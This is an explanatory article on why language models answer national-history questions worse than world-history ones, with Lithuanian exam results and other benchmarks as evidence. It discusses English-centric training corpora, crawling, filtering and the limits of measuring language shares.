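# English-centric training data and language models' uneven knowledge of national history

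## How a language model comes to answer a history question

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many school and university students now ask them history questions. The models often do better on world history than on the history of smaller countries. The usual explanation, which may well be part of the reason, is that developers train them on English-centric corpora, meaning collections of text in which English has a far larger share than any other language. A fact can also be lost at several points between a page in the corpus and the model's answer.

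In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages*, Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues (2025) give this sample of the questions they put to models, from a Lithuanian history exam: "In which language was the Third Statute of Lithuania written?" The options are (A) Lithuanian, (B) Polish, (C) Latin and (D) Ruthenian, and the correct answer is D.

The Third Statute was the law code of the Grand Duchy of Lithuania, which in the sixteenth century also included present-day Belarus and, until 1569, much of Ukraine. King Sigismund III Vasa ratified the code in 1588. Its drafters used Ruthenian, the written language of the Grand Duchy's chancery, which Theodore Ciuciura describes in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Lithuanian Statute* entry (1993) as a mixture of Church Slavonic, Ukrainian and Belarusian. The wrong options are all tempting. Lithuanian shares its name with the country.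 Latin was the language of much European law, and scholars had translated earlier versions of the Statute into it. Polish is perhaps the most tempting, because a Polish translation appeared in 1614 and for generations afterwards printers issued the code only in Polish, according to *Rosyjski rękopis III Statutu litewskiego ze zbiorów Biblioteki m.st. Warszawy* (2020), an article about a manuscript translation into Russian.

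### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Developers collect a very large corpus of text from across the internet and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable after that text. It repeats this over the whole corpus.

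Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The drafters wrote the Third Statute of Lithuania in Ruthenian." Early in training, when the model reaches "in", it spreads its probability over thousands of words, and one adjustment to its parameters barely changes that. If many documents contain the same statement, the adjustments add up until "Ruthenian" is the most likely next word. The model can now reproduce the fact, although it stores no readable copy of the sentence. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) wrote in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that their model distributes knowledge over its parameters in a way they could not explain, and that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any given fact. A model can also lose a fact it has learned, because later text adjusts the same parameters.

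Repetition matters more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn from any text, with birthdays, which follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. They derive a lower limit on errors for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning is based on an old statistical method that uses the share of things seen only once to estimate how much hasn't been seen at all.

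How far this applies to history depends on the fact. The date a minor treaty took effect is about as arbitrary as a birthday. The language of the Third Statute is less arbitrary, because the first two Statutes were also in Ruthenian, and a model that has learned this has some basis for guessing the language of the third.

Researchers estimate how often a fact occurs in a model's training data by counting the documents in which its two parts appear together, a number called its fact frequency. Here the parts are the Statute and the Ruthenian language. Scholars also call the language Old Belarusian, Old Ukrainian or Chancery Slavonic, so a search for the word "Ruthenian" misses documents that use only those names. For this reason, *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge from training text into models, relies on mentions of the thing under any name instead of matching strings of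 letters.

After pretraining, developers put the model through post-training, a shorter stage in which it learns to answer questions and follow instructions. Many recent models also learn to write intermediate text, called thinking, before the final answer. Post-training can add facts, but much of its effect is on how well the model uses the facts it already has.

### Closed-book tests and chance level

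Testers find out what a model has retained by giving it a question and nothing else. Roberts and colleagues called this closed-book question answering, after exams for which students must memorise the material. In the open-book version, the model may consult documents or search the web. Many chatbots do search, so a closed-book score measures the model's memory and can differ a good deal from the accuracy users see in the finished product.

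Most closed-book history tests are multiple-choice, because a program can mark them. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the right letter. With four options, guessing would earn 25%, and this is the chance level. A model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest can expect a score of

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. Guessing also makes gaps in knowledge look smaller. If a model knows 80% of the answers on world history and 60% on the history of Lithuania, its expected scores are 85% and 70%, so a 20-point gap in knowledge becomes a 15-point gap in scores. Scores near the chance level provide very little information, because random guessing on a 500-question test will produce a score between about 21% and 29% nineteen times out of twenty.

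A model that guesses can usually rule out some of the options. If it rules out Latin and Lithuanian on the Statute question, it has an even chance of being right without knowing the answer. A model can also do worse than chance if it repeatedly chooses plausible wrong options, such as Polish, or fails to answer in the required form. Kostiuk and colleagues marked an output as wrong whenever they could not extract a single letter from it. Choosing a letter does not show that a model is confident, because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank always rewards guessing.

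Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish recall, such as remembering a name, from recognition, such as picking it from a list. To recognise a fact, a model need only choose among a few short outputs, whereas to recall it, the model has to build the answer token by token from its entire vocabulary. Multiple-choice questions are closer to recognition. A model may choose "Ruthenian" when it is printed under D even if it would never have produced the word unaided, so these tests probably overstate somewhat how much models can recall.

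### Four steps to a correct answer

For a model to reach D by knowledge and not by luck, four things have to go right.

1. The model understands the question. It has to connect "Third Statute of Lithuania" with the code of 1588, in whatever language the question comes, and take "written" to refer to the original and not to the translation that people later used.
2. It has met the fact in training, often enough to retain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it first appeared. English text offers few such contexts for some facts. Plateris (1965), in *Codification of the Law in the Grand Duchy of Lithuania*, called the Statute "virtually unknown in Western Europe and in America".
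3. It recalls the fact. Recall means producing an encoded fact when the question puts it in other words or comes at it from another direction. Perhaps the model met the Statute in a passage on the history of Belarusian, as an example of a text in the old chancery language. The exam question starts from the other end, with the Statute, and the model has to get from there to the language.
4. It draws any inference needed. Plateris describes the language of the Statute as the official one of the Lithuanian Chancery, a Slavic tongue in Cyrillic characters, and at that point gives it no name. A model that had retained only this could still work out the answer. Lithuanian and Latin are not Slavic languages, and Polish is Slavic but uses the Latin alphabet, which leaves Ruthenian.

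Four models could all answer B, Polish, for different reasons. The first might interpret the question as being about the edition in common use. The second might have no training data containing the fact, and default to the language of Lithuania's larger partner. The third might complete a sentence from an encyclopedia article on the Statute correctly, but fail to retrieve the fact when given the exam's wording. The fourth might narrow the answer to a Slavic language, then select the best-known one on the list. All four would get no points, and a thousand such questions would make the score more precise without showing which step failed.

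Correct answers are also ambiguous, even when they aren't lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues have a category for facts that a model hasn't encoded but gets right by inference from other things it has encoded. For example, a model might know that the Statute ordered land clerks to write their documents in Ruthenian, and conclude that the Statute was probably written in Ruthenian too. Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off when they test for encoding, because a model with thinking on could have either remembered the answer or deduced it.

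To locate a failure, researchers have to change how they test the model and see whether the answer changes. They can ask the question in another language, let the model reason before answering, or give it a passage that contains the answer. If the model still chooses "Polish" when given the relevant encyclopedia page, something other than a missing fact is causing the error. None of these changes isolates one step perfectly. Reasoning can help with both recall and inference, and a question in another language may be both easier to understand and closer to the text the model learned the fact from.

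### The language of the question and the country it concerns

A national-history question is about one country's past, as taught in that country's schools. A world-history question is about events taught in many countries' schools; some studies call this general or global history. The French Revolution is national history in French schools and world history in Lithuanian ones. The division is partly a matter of convention. Kostiuk and colleagues classified a question as Lithuanian history if it mentioned Lithuania or a Lithuanian historical figure, or concerned a state that Lithuania had belonged to or that had occupied it. Under this rule, some questions about the Soviet Union after 1940 count as Lithuanian history.

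The country a question is about and the language it is asked in can vary independently. Someone can ask about the French Revolution in Lithuanian, or about the Third Statute of Lithuania in English. A tester who compared a Lithuanian history exam in Lithuanian with an American one in English would change both at once, so a low score on the Lithuanian exam could mean either that the model reads Lithuanian poorly or that it knows little about Lithuania.

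Kostiuk and colleagues kept the facts fixed and varied the language. They used software to translate the same Lithuanian questions into English, and from English into Danish, Finnish, Swedish, Estonian, Latvian, Ukrainian and Arabic. If a model misses the Statute question in Lithuanian but gets it right in English, it has evidently retained something about the Statute (or guessed well), and the trouble lies in understanding or recall. If it fails in all nine languages, it is more likely to lack the fact, though this is far from certain.

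Translation can also introduce errors. If the software had translated the Lithuanian option *rusėnų* as "Russian" in the English version, the question would have had no correct answer, and every version translated from the English would probably have repeated the mistake. Comparing national with world history within a single language avoids this problem, but examiners may ask for finer detail about their own country than about others.

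### Three explanations and their remedies

Three explanations for the weakness on national history are in play, and they place the fault at different steps.

The first explanation is that facts about smaller countries appear too rarely in English-centric corpora for models to encode them. A developer who accepted this would add text from and about those countries to the pretraining data, or build a larger model, which can retain more rare facts.

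The second explanation is that the model has stored the facts but has trouble recalling them. It may fail an exam question even though it could supply the same fact when completing a sentence in the right context. If so, training on more text would be a slow and expensive fix. Calderon and colleagues, who develop this explanation for facts in general, suggest that developers use post-training and let the model think before it answers.

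Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) propose the third in *Lost in Historical Time?*, their study of the Polish school-leaving exam. They suggest that on the hardest questions, models know the facts about a historical period but can't reason within it. If so, a developer would presumably have models practise the historian's work of dating documents, putting events in order and asking who wrote a source and why. The Statute question needs little of this, so a model could answer every question of its kind correctly and still be poor at historical reasoning.

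## How much worse models do on national history than on world history

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from Lithuanian school exams, which mix questions about Lithuania with questions about the rest of the world. Poor Lithuanian should lower a model's scores on both kinds of question, so a difference between the two scores suggests another cause. When Kostiuk and colleagues asked such questions in Lithuanian, one model did 16 percentage points worse on Lithuanian history than on general history. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did 2 points worse.

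### 550 exam questions in nine languages

Kostiuk and colleagues took their questions from EXAMS, a public collection of high-school exam questions released in 2020. They discarded the questions that needed a picture and sorted the remaining 550 into Lithuanian history and general history. The Lithuanian group includes the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth and the Soviet Union after 1940. Foreign historians have written a great deal about both, so this group is probably a little easier than a strictly Lithuanian one would be.

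For each question, the model received an instruction in English, then four solved examples and the question in the language being tested. The examples were about Lithuania after 2020 and did not overlap with the 550 questions. ChatGPT translated poorly into Estonian and Latvian, so for those languages Kostiuk and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to translate directly from Lithuanian instead of through English.

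Kostiuk and colleagues presented their results in Tallinn in March 2025. They compared eight multilingual models, all from 2024. GPT-4o is a commercial model whose size OpenAI has not published. The other seven are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and the number before the "B" in each name is its parameter count in billions. The table shows percentage scores on the original Lithuanian questions and on the English translations, with 95% margins of error (±). The calculation of these margins follows the table.

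| Model | Lithuanian history, in Lithuanian | General history, in Lithuanian | Gap | Lithuanian history, in English | General history, in English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 93 | 2 ± 5 | 90 | 92 | 2 ± 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74 | 87 | 13 ± 7 | 80 | 90 | 10 ± 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 84 | 8 ± 7 | 78 | 85 | 7 ± 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 49 | 2 ± 8 | 64 | 83 | 19 ± 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 63 | 16 ± 8 | 57 | 74 | 17 ± 8 |
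| Mistral Nemo 12B | 38 | 43 | 5 ± 8 | 49 | 64 | 15 ± 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40 | 41 | 1 ± 8 | 57 | 65 | 8 ± 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 35 | 0 ± 8 | 50 | 66 | 16 ± 8 |

In Kostiuk and colleagues' results, GPT-4o did better on general history in eight of the nine languages, by 2 to 5 points, and worse by one point in Latvian, although they write that every model except GPT-4o did better on general history. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the weakest models, was the most frequent exception. When the questions were in Latvian, it scored 37% on Lithuanian history and 33% on general history.

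They also write that they expected the gap because developers train such models on data biased towards English. That may be right, but they did not test it. One way to test it would be to count how often the facts behind the questions appear in a model's training corpus, but the developers of these models have not released theirs.

### How large a gap has to be

The scores would have been slightly different if the examiners had set other questions, and the size of the difference depends on how many questions are in each group. Kostiuk and colleagues do not report these numbers, but their combined scores allow an estimate. Qwen2.5 7B, asked in English, scored 64% on Lithuanian history, 83% on general history and 73% on all 550 questions. Since 73% is about halfway between the other two scores, the groups must be about equal in size. Allowing for rounding, the published scores fit a Lithuanian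 group of roughly 260 to 290 questions, so 275 in each group is a reasonable estimate.

For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error of a gap combines those of the two scores. For Qwen2.5 72B, asked in Lithuanian, it is

√(0.74 × 0.26/275 + 0.87 × 0.13/275) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points. Nineteen times out of twenty, the luck of the draw would move the gap by less than about twice that, which is 6.5 points. The measured gap is 13 points, so the true one probably lies somewhere between 6 and 20.

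By this standard, three of the eight models have a real gap when asked in Lithuanian. The gaps for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B are clearly outside the margin, and the gap for Llama 3.1 70B is narrowly outside it. In English, six models have a real gap, though Llama 3.1 70B's is again only narrowly outside the margin. GPT-4o's gap is within the margin in both languages. Confirming a 2-point gap at its level of accuracy would take about 1,400 questions in each group.

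GPT-4o's gap averages 2.6 points across the nine languages and almost always has the same direction, but pooling the languages adds limited evidence because the questions are the same in each. If the Lithuanian group happened to contain a few unusually obscure questions, GPT-4o would tend to miss them in every language. Other models would probably miss them too, so agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks.

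Results from a much smaller model suggest how large a gap luck can produce. Kostiuk and colleagues also tested GPT-SW3, a family of models that the research centre AI Sweden built mainly for the Nordic languages. Asked in English, the smallest version, with 126 million parameters, scored 27% on Lithuanian history, 7 points higher than its 20% on general history. This model is unlikely to know more about Lithuania than about the rest of the world. It was most likely guessing, perhaps favouring certain answer letters.

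### Small gaps among the weakest and the strongest models

When the questions were in Lithuanian, the gap was small for the weakest models, large for some mid-ranked models and small again for GPT-4o.

A test like this can hardly detect a gap in the weakest models. By the guessing formula, a score of 35% corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers, so Llama 3.2 3B was guessing on most questions of both kinds. When asked in English, it scored 50% on Lithuanian history and 66% on world history, a gap of 16 points. Qwen2.5 7B's gap grew from 2 points in Lithuanian to 19 in English. The models' similar scores in Lithuanian therefore don't show that they know Lithuanian history as well as world history.

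GPT-4o has the opposite problem. It gets 91% of the Lithuanian questions right, so it can score at most 9 points higher on general history. This ceiling probably explains only part of its small gap, though. Qwen2.5 72B had twice the error rate on Lithuanian history as on general history, 26% against 13%. With the same ratio, GPT-4o would have missed 14% of the Lithuanian questions, a gap of 7 points. That is just outside its margin of error, so GPT-4o's knowledge is probably more even than Qwen's.

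Newer models have a similar pattern on the Polish school-leaving exam. Trzoss and colleagues found a negligible gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both scored above 96% overall. The other six models had gaps of 2.3 to 10.8 points.

### Expert questions about every region of the world

School exams mostly test facts that many people have written about. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) covers more specialist knowledge. Its questions come from Seshat, a research database on some 600 past societies, most of which existed between the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a feature such as writing, and the model has to choose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The "inferred" answers apply when historians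 have only indirect evidence. Hauser and colleagues put the roughly 36,000 questions to seven models in August 2024.

The right answer is "present" for 47% of the questions, so a model could get 47% by always choosing it. To remove this advantage, Hauser and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which they calculate by working out the accuracy separately for each of the four right answers and taking the average. A model that always answers "present" then gets 25%, the same as one that guesses at random. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 46%, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, had 33.6%. According to the item-by-item results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, GPT-4 Turbo was right on 53% of the questions without the balancing, only 6 points better than always answering "present".

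Part of the difficulty is telling evidence from inference. But even when Hauser and colleagues restricted the test to "present" and "absent", the best score was only 63%, where chance would give 50%. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, told the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute behind much of the work, that language models are "great for basic facts" but not yet up to PhD-level history.

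The regional scores, as balanced accuracy in percent, were as follows.

| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | Average of seven models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2 | 42.1 | 2,178 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 46.7 | 40.7 | 8,140 |
| Northern America | 46.3 | 40.4 | 1,915 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 46.1 | 39.5 | 8,525 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 44.7 | 39.4 | 8,432 |
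| Europe | 44.4 | 38.9 | 4,828 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6 | 36.5 | 1,547 |
| Oceania | 38.0 | 35.5 | 1,012 |

The models scored lowest on Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, as expected if they do worst where training text is scarcest. Hauser and colleagues see a likely bias in training here and call for more balanced data. Europe's score fits this explanation less well. The models did slightly better on Central and Southern Asia, even though English-language writers have covered European history extensively. The high score for Northern America also gives the explanation little support, because the questions there concern the peoples around Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, and the Finger Lakes, and hardly cover United States history as taught in American schools.

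Some of the regional difference may also reflect differences between topics, if the mix of topics varies from region to region. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.1% on legal systems and 38.6% on social mobility, a gap as wide as the one between its best and worst regions. The test may also overstate how much the models know about countries where historians publish in other languages. Seshat's researchers worked mostly from English-language scholarship, so the questions largely omit facts that only local historians have recorded. Hauser and colleagues expect the test to become harder for places such as China, Japan and Latin America as they add to the database.

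GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE but only 38.7% on the period since 1500 CE, and Llama 3 70B fell from 55.8% to 35.0%. This is the study's most unexpected result, because people have written far more about the last five centuries than about the Neolithic. If more training text simply meant better scores, both models should have done better on the recent period.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that models cope well with the limited historical knowledge of early periods but struggle with the complexity of later ones. They doubt that the number of entries in the Seshat database explains the difference. For the Basin of Mexico between 5000 and 1000 BCE, Seshat has about as many entries for the later part of the period as for the earlier part, but GPT-4 Turbo did better on the earlier part.

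Another possibility is that the early questions are easier to work out. A model can infer that a Neolithic village had no law courts or written records without knowing anything about that particular village. Balancing the accuracy does not remove this advantage, because the model could use similar reasoning to infer which simple tools the villagers probably had.

### Tests from France, Kazakhstan and Estonia

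French local history can be as obscure as Lithuanian history, even though historians have written far more about France than about Lithuania. In *Évaluation des capacités de réponse de larges modèles de langage (LLM)*, Chartier, Dakkoune and colleagues (2024) asked ten models 62 questions about Poitou, a former province in western France. The questions range from the birthplace of Cardinal Richelieu to the founding date of a forge at Lhommaizé. The researchers reworded and repeated the questions, collected 5,360 answers, and marked them by hand with the help of historians. The same group later built HiBenchLLM, a benchmark, or standard test, for questions that historians ask.

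The models had to write their answers in full, so guessing helped very little. GPT-4, the best of the ten, gave a fully correct answer 54% of the time. The average was 34%, or 53% if partly correct answers are included. The marking was strict. When asked where the battle of 1356 took place, a model had to name Nouaillé-Maupertuis to be fully correct, and "near Poitiers" was only partly correct.

These results suggest that models can do poorly on obscure topics even when the country is large and well documented. But Chartier and colleagues asked no comparable questions about world history, so their results can't show how much worse the models do on national history. The low scores are also partly due to strict marking and the age of the models, which date from 2023 or earlier.

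*KazMMLU* (Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) could support a much larger comparison than the Lithuanian data. It contains 23,000 questions in Kazakh and Russian from exams, textbooks and professional tests, with Kazakh history and world history as separate subjects. However, the published scores combine both with literature, philosophy and art under "humanities". With instructions in English, GPT-4o scored 83.3% on this group, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 78.9% and Llama 3.1 70B 57.4%.

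The humanities were GPT-4o's best group, well ahead of mathematics, science and medicine at 70%. Given that result, a very low score on Kazakh history would be a little surprising, but a moderate gap between Kazakh and world history could easily disappear in the average. Every question is labelled by subject, so anyone with the dataset and access to the models could calculate the two history scores.

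An Estonian collection has a similar limitation. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, pairs 1,614 questions based on Estonia's curriculum, including history, with an Estonian version of MMLU, the widely used multiple-choice test on which *KazMMLU* is modeled. MMLU covers 57 subjects from a largely American point of view. Comparing the two sets is a sensible way to find out whether a translated test can stand in for a local one, but it would not isolate a national-history gap, because the sets differ in subject matter and probably in difficulty.

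### Could the tests themselves produce the gap?

Difficulty is also the most serious worry about the Lithuanian result, since nobody has matched its two groups of questions for difficulty. An examiner in Vilnius might ask for the year of a minor uprising at home but only for the general causes of the French Revolution. Such differences can change scores greatly. GPT-4 Turbo scored 46% on the expert questions in HiST-LLM but 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, as Hauser and colleagues point out.

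*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, includes seven models' scores on practice papers for Advanced Placement, a programme of university-level courses in American high schools. All seven did worse on US history than on world history. Llama 3 8B scored 78% on US history and 94% on world history, and GPT-4o scored 95% and 100%. No country's history is better covered in English than that of the United States, so these scores are rough evidence that a shortage of English text is not the only cause of the national-history gap.

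These exams were short. The scores are consistent with about 41 questions on US history and 34 on world history, so GPT-4o's 5-point gap comes from two wrong answers. Only Llama 3 8B's gap, 16 points with a margin of error of 15, is too large to be easily explained by chance. The older GPT-4 did better on US history than on world history, according to Hauser and colleagues. This evidence is weak, but Llama 3 8B, a small model, still did 16 points worse on the national history that English text covers best. That gap is as large as the biggest one in the Lithuanian-language test, though harder questions could well explain part of the Lithuanian gap.

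GPT-4o's results are some evidence against the explanation that the national history questions were simply harder, because it should then have done worse on them too. Lithuanian students' marks on each question would help show how hard the questions were, although the comparison would be skewed because students spend more time on their own country's history.

Kostiuk and colleagues had two native speakers per language each check 100 translated questions, and the reviewers approved 77% on average. The two reviewers' approval rates were close for Swedish (99% and 94%) but far apart for Estonian (87% and 46%). A rejected question may still be answerable, since reviewers could reject a translation for a change of emphasis alone.

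Poor translation cannot explain the gap in Lithuanian, because the questions were written in Lithuanian. If poor translation widened the gap in other languages, Estonian should have one of the largest gaps. Qwen2.5 72B had a gap of 13 points in Lithuanian and 12 in both Swedish and Estonian. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 16 points in both Lithuanian and Swedish and 12 in Estonian. Llama 3.1 70B had a wider gap in Estonian (13 points) than in Lithuanian (8 points), but its gap in Swedish, which was well translated, was 12 points.

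**Answer format.** The program that marked the Lithuanian test would have rejected an answer such as "not A but D" because it contains two of the answer letters. Results from Kazakhstan suggest that such details can affect scores a lot. When Togmanov and colleagues gave the instructions in Kazakh instead of English but kept the questions the same, DeepSeek V3's score on the humanities questions fell from 78.9% to 47.8%, while GPT-4o scored 83% either way. They extracted both models' answers from free text and do not explain the drop. It seems more likely that DeepSeek V3 wrote many answers in a form their program failed to recognise than that it lost so much knowledge of history.

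Such failures lower a model's scores but do not necessarily create a gap. If the program rejects one answer in five in both groups, a true gap of 15 points shrinks to 12. A false gap would appear only if the model broke the format more often on Lithuanian questions, perhaps by discussing several options when it is unsure. Kostiuk and colleagues do not report how many answers their program rejected, so this remains possible. Mistral Nemo 12B is the most suspicious case, because it scored 35% on Lithuanian history in Swedish, while Llama 3.2, with a quarter of the parameters, scored 42%.

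Togmanov and colleagues avoided the problem for the open-weight models in *KazMMLU* by taking the answer letter to which each model assigned the highest probability. The same method would work for seven of the eight models in the Lithuanian study.

Some of these models may have trained on the EXAMS collection, which had been public, answers included, for about four years when they came out. A model that had memorised the exams would do well on both the national and the general questions, so a leak would tend to hide a gap between them. A leak could create a gap only if more of the general questions leaked, which might happen because other countries' exams and quiz sites contain similar questions. But that is close to the training-text explanation itself, since quizzes about the French Revolution are part of why it is so common in the corpus.

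Public data does not guarantee a high score. Seshat's researchers had already published 14,000 of the entries behind HiST-LLM, yet no model reached a balanced accuracy of 50% on the full test. GPT-4o's scores on the Lithuanian exams also do not show that the exams were in its training data. It did best on the original Lithuanian wording, as a model that had memorised the exams would, but by only one point over the English translation. If it had seen the answers, its true gap could be larger than 2 points.

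## The case that the training text contains too little about smaller countries

People write less about Lithuania than about France, developers keep only some of what people write, and models learn facts poorly when those facts appear rarely in the training text. Each claim has separate evidence, and together they make a stronger case than the fact that models train mostly on English. If Lithuania is at a disadvantage at every stage, the disadvantages multiply, so a moderate shortage of text on the web can become a severe gap in the model's knowledge.

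### Wikipedia's coverage of national histories

Wikipedia is a good place to start measuring because it covers every country in many languages and developers often train models on it. For *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017), Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues started with the English article "History of X" for each of the 193 UN member states. They gathered the matching articles in the 30 largest editions in languages native to Europe, and every article they linked to. This gave them 14,927 articles for Italy and 394 for the Federated States of Micronesia.

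The count dates from July 2016, and some of the linked articles probably have little to do with the country's past. Micronesia has more articles per person than Italy, which has several hundred times as many people. But an exam in a small country has about as many questions as one in a large country, and a model has only 1/38 as much material for answering questions about Micronesia as it has for Italy.

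Samoilenko and colleagues also extracted some 17 million year numbers, from 1000 to 2016, to see which periods the articles cover most. For each country, they randomly drew as many dates as its articles contained from the pool for all countries, 1,000 times, and looked for decades that the real articles mention far more often than the random draws did. European countries had such decades throughout the millennium. The Americas before Columbus and Oceania before European contact had none, and across most of Africa they clustered around colonisation and independence. This is consistent with HiST-LLM, in which models scored lowest on Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. However, the choice of European languages favours Europe in the comparison, and editions in Chinese or Arabic might look different.

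Wikipedia editions in local languages make up for some of the shortage. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical narratives, cites earlier research showing that each edition favours its own speakers' part of the world, and that non-English editions cite millions of sources missing from the English one. Training on all of the Lithuanian edition would therefore probably expose a model to many facts that the English edition omits. Samoilenko and colleagues found that the editions mostly emphasise the same years in a country's history, but two editions can both cover the 1940s at length while only one of them describes what happened in a particular Lithuanian town.

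Wikipedia does not cover records that exist only on paper. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on facts that appear rarely, states that models do worst on the history of places whose records were digitized late or unevenly.

### From the web to the corpus

Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new collection of more than two billion web pages about once a month. According to a Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's overview page, at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Common Crawl (2024) has acknowledged that the data "has always been biased towards English content" and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites it should visit.

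Some of the bias may come from how the crawler chooses pages. It prioritizes sites with high harmonic centrality, meaning sites that other sites can reach through few links. The site of a museum in a small Lithuanian town is unlikely to be one of them. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. When it visited sites in order of centrality, it reached about half as many top-level domains (address endings such as .lt and .fr) as when it visited them at random. Centrality probably reduces the real crawler's coverage of small countries less than the simulation suggests, because the real crawler is less restricted. In the early 2024 crawl that Ostendorff examined, it had fetched nearly all the known pages of most sites, though this finding doesn't cover sites that the crawler has never discovered.

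Developers then sort the pages by language, which is difficult. *CommonLID* (2026) introduces a test of language-identification programs on web text in 109 languages. According to Common Crawl, which helped to build the test, the best of eight programs had an F1 score of only 60 out of 100. The F1 score falls when a program misses pages in a language or wrongly assigns pages to it. A misidentified page may end up in the wrong collection or in none. Lithuanian pages are probably misidentified less often than pages in most of the 109 languages, because Lithuanian is a national language with a standard spelling.

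Filters meant to remove spam and badly written pages come next. Some are simple rules, such as limits on average word length, and a limit that suits English can be badly wrong for a language with longer words. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in more than a thousand languages, excludes from its comparison any setting where a single filter would remove over 75% of the text in one of the test languages.

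Other filters are classifiers, small models that score each page for quality. Developers usually train them on good English text, but Ostendorff found no general pattern of classifiers rejecting text in other languages. One widely used classifier, DCLM, gave the median non-English site a score of 0.29 and the median English site 0.0005. A classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English ones. Such scores may be a poor measure of a Lithuanian history page's quality, but they don't show that English-trained filters always discard it.

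Making better filters for small languages is difficult. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that existing methods either need good text in each language or have test results only for languages with plenty of it. The Swiss team that built the open model Apertus filtered for quality only in the 20 languages with the most text, because the supply drops off quickly after that, and left the rest unfiltered (*Apertus*, 2025). Filtering had reduced the text in the large languages, so the team used only part of the unfiltered text to keep the proportions found on the web.

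### Estimating language shares from a model's own output

Most developers have not followed Apertus. English made up 89.7% of the training text for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and few companies have published a breakdown by language since. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) therefore estimated each language's share from the text that the models generate.

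Takase and Honda gave each model only the marker for the beginning of a text and had it generate 1,000 tokens, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. They did this 100,000 times per model and used a program to identify the language of each text. Pretraining trains a model to match the probabilities in its corpus, so if 5% of the corpus is in German, about 5% of the generated texts should be too. Post-training changes these proportions, so they used models that had only been pretrained.

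For comparison, they sampled 100,000 longer pages from Common Crawl. The table shows their estimates in percent. The last column combines all languages outside Common Crawl's ten largest, including Lithuanian.

| | English | Largest other language | Outside the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | Russian, 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | Chinese, 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.7 | Chinese, 16.2 | 1.9 |
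| Qwen3 | 73.4 | Chinese, 22.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | Spanish, 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Sarashina2.2 | 73.7 | Japanese, 21.3 | 1.1 |

To check the method, Takase and Honda compared its ranking of languages with the one Meta had published for Llama 2. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings for two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.77 and 0.80, and those for three models with public corpora scored between 0.61 and 0.71. These checks test only the order of the languages, so an estimate could get the order right and still put English ten percentage points too high. Meta's technical report gives some support to the estimate for Llama 3.1. It puts multilingual text at about 8% of the training mix, close to the estimated 7.7% for languages other than English.

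The last column matters most for small countries. Smaller languages make up 15.3% of the Common Crawl sample but only 1.7% of Llama 3.1's output, a ninefold drop, while the English share more than doubles. Relative to the raw crawl, a page in English therefore has about 19 times as much weight in Llama 3.1's training as a page in a smaller language. For Google's Gemma 3, it has less than 4 times as much. Some of this difference may come from adding books and other English sources outside Common Crawl rather than from discarding pages in languages such as Lithuanian, but the effect on the proportions is the same.

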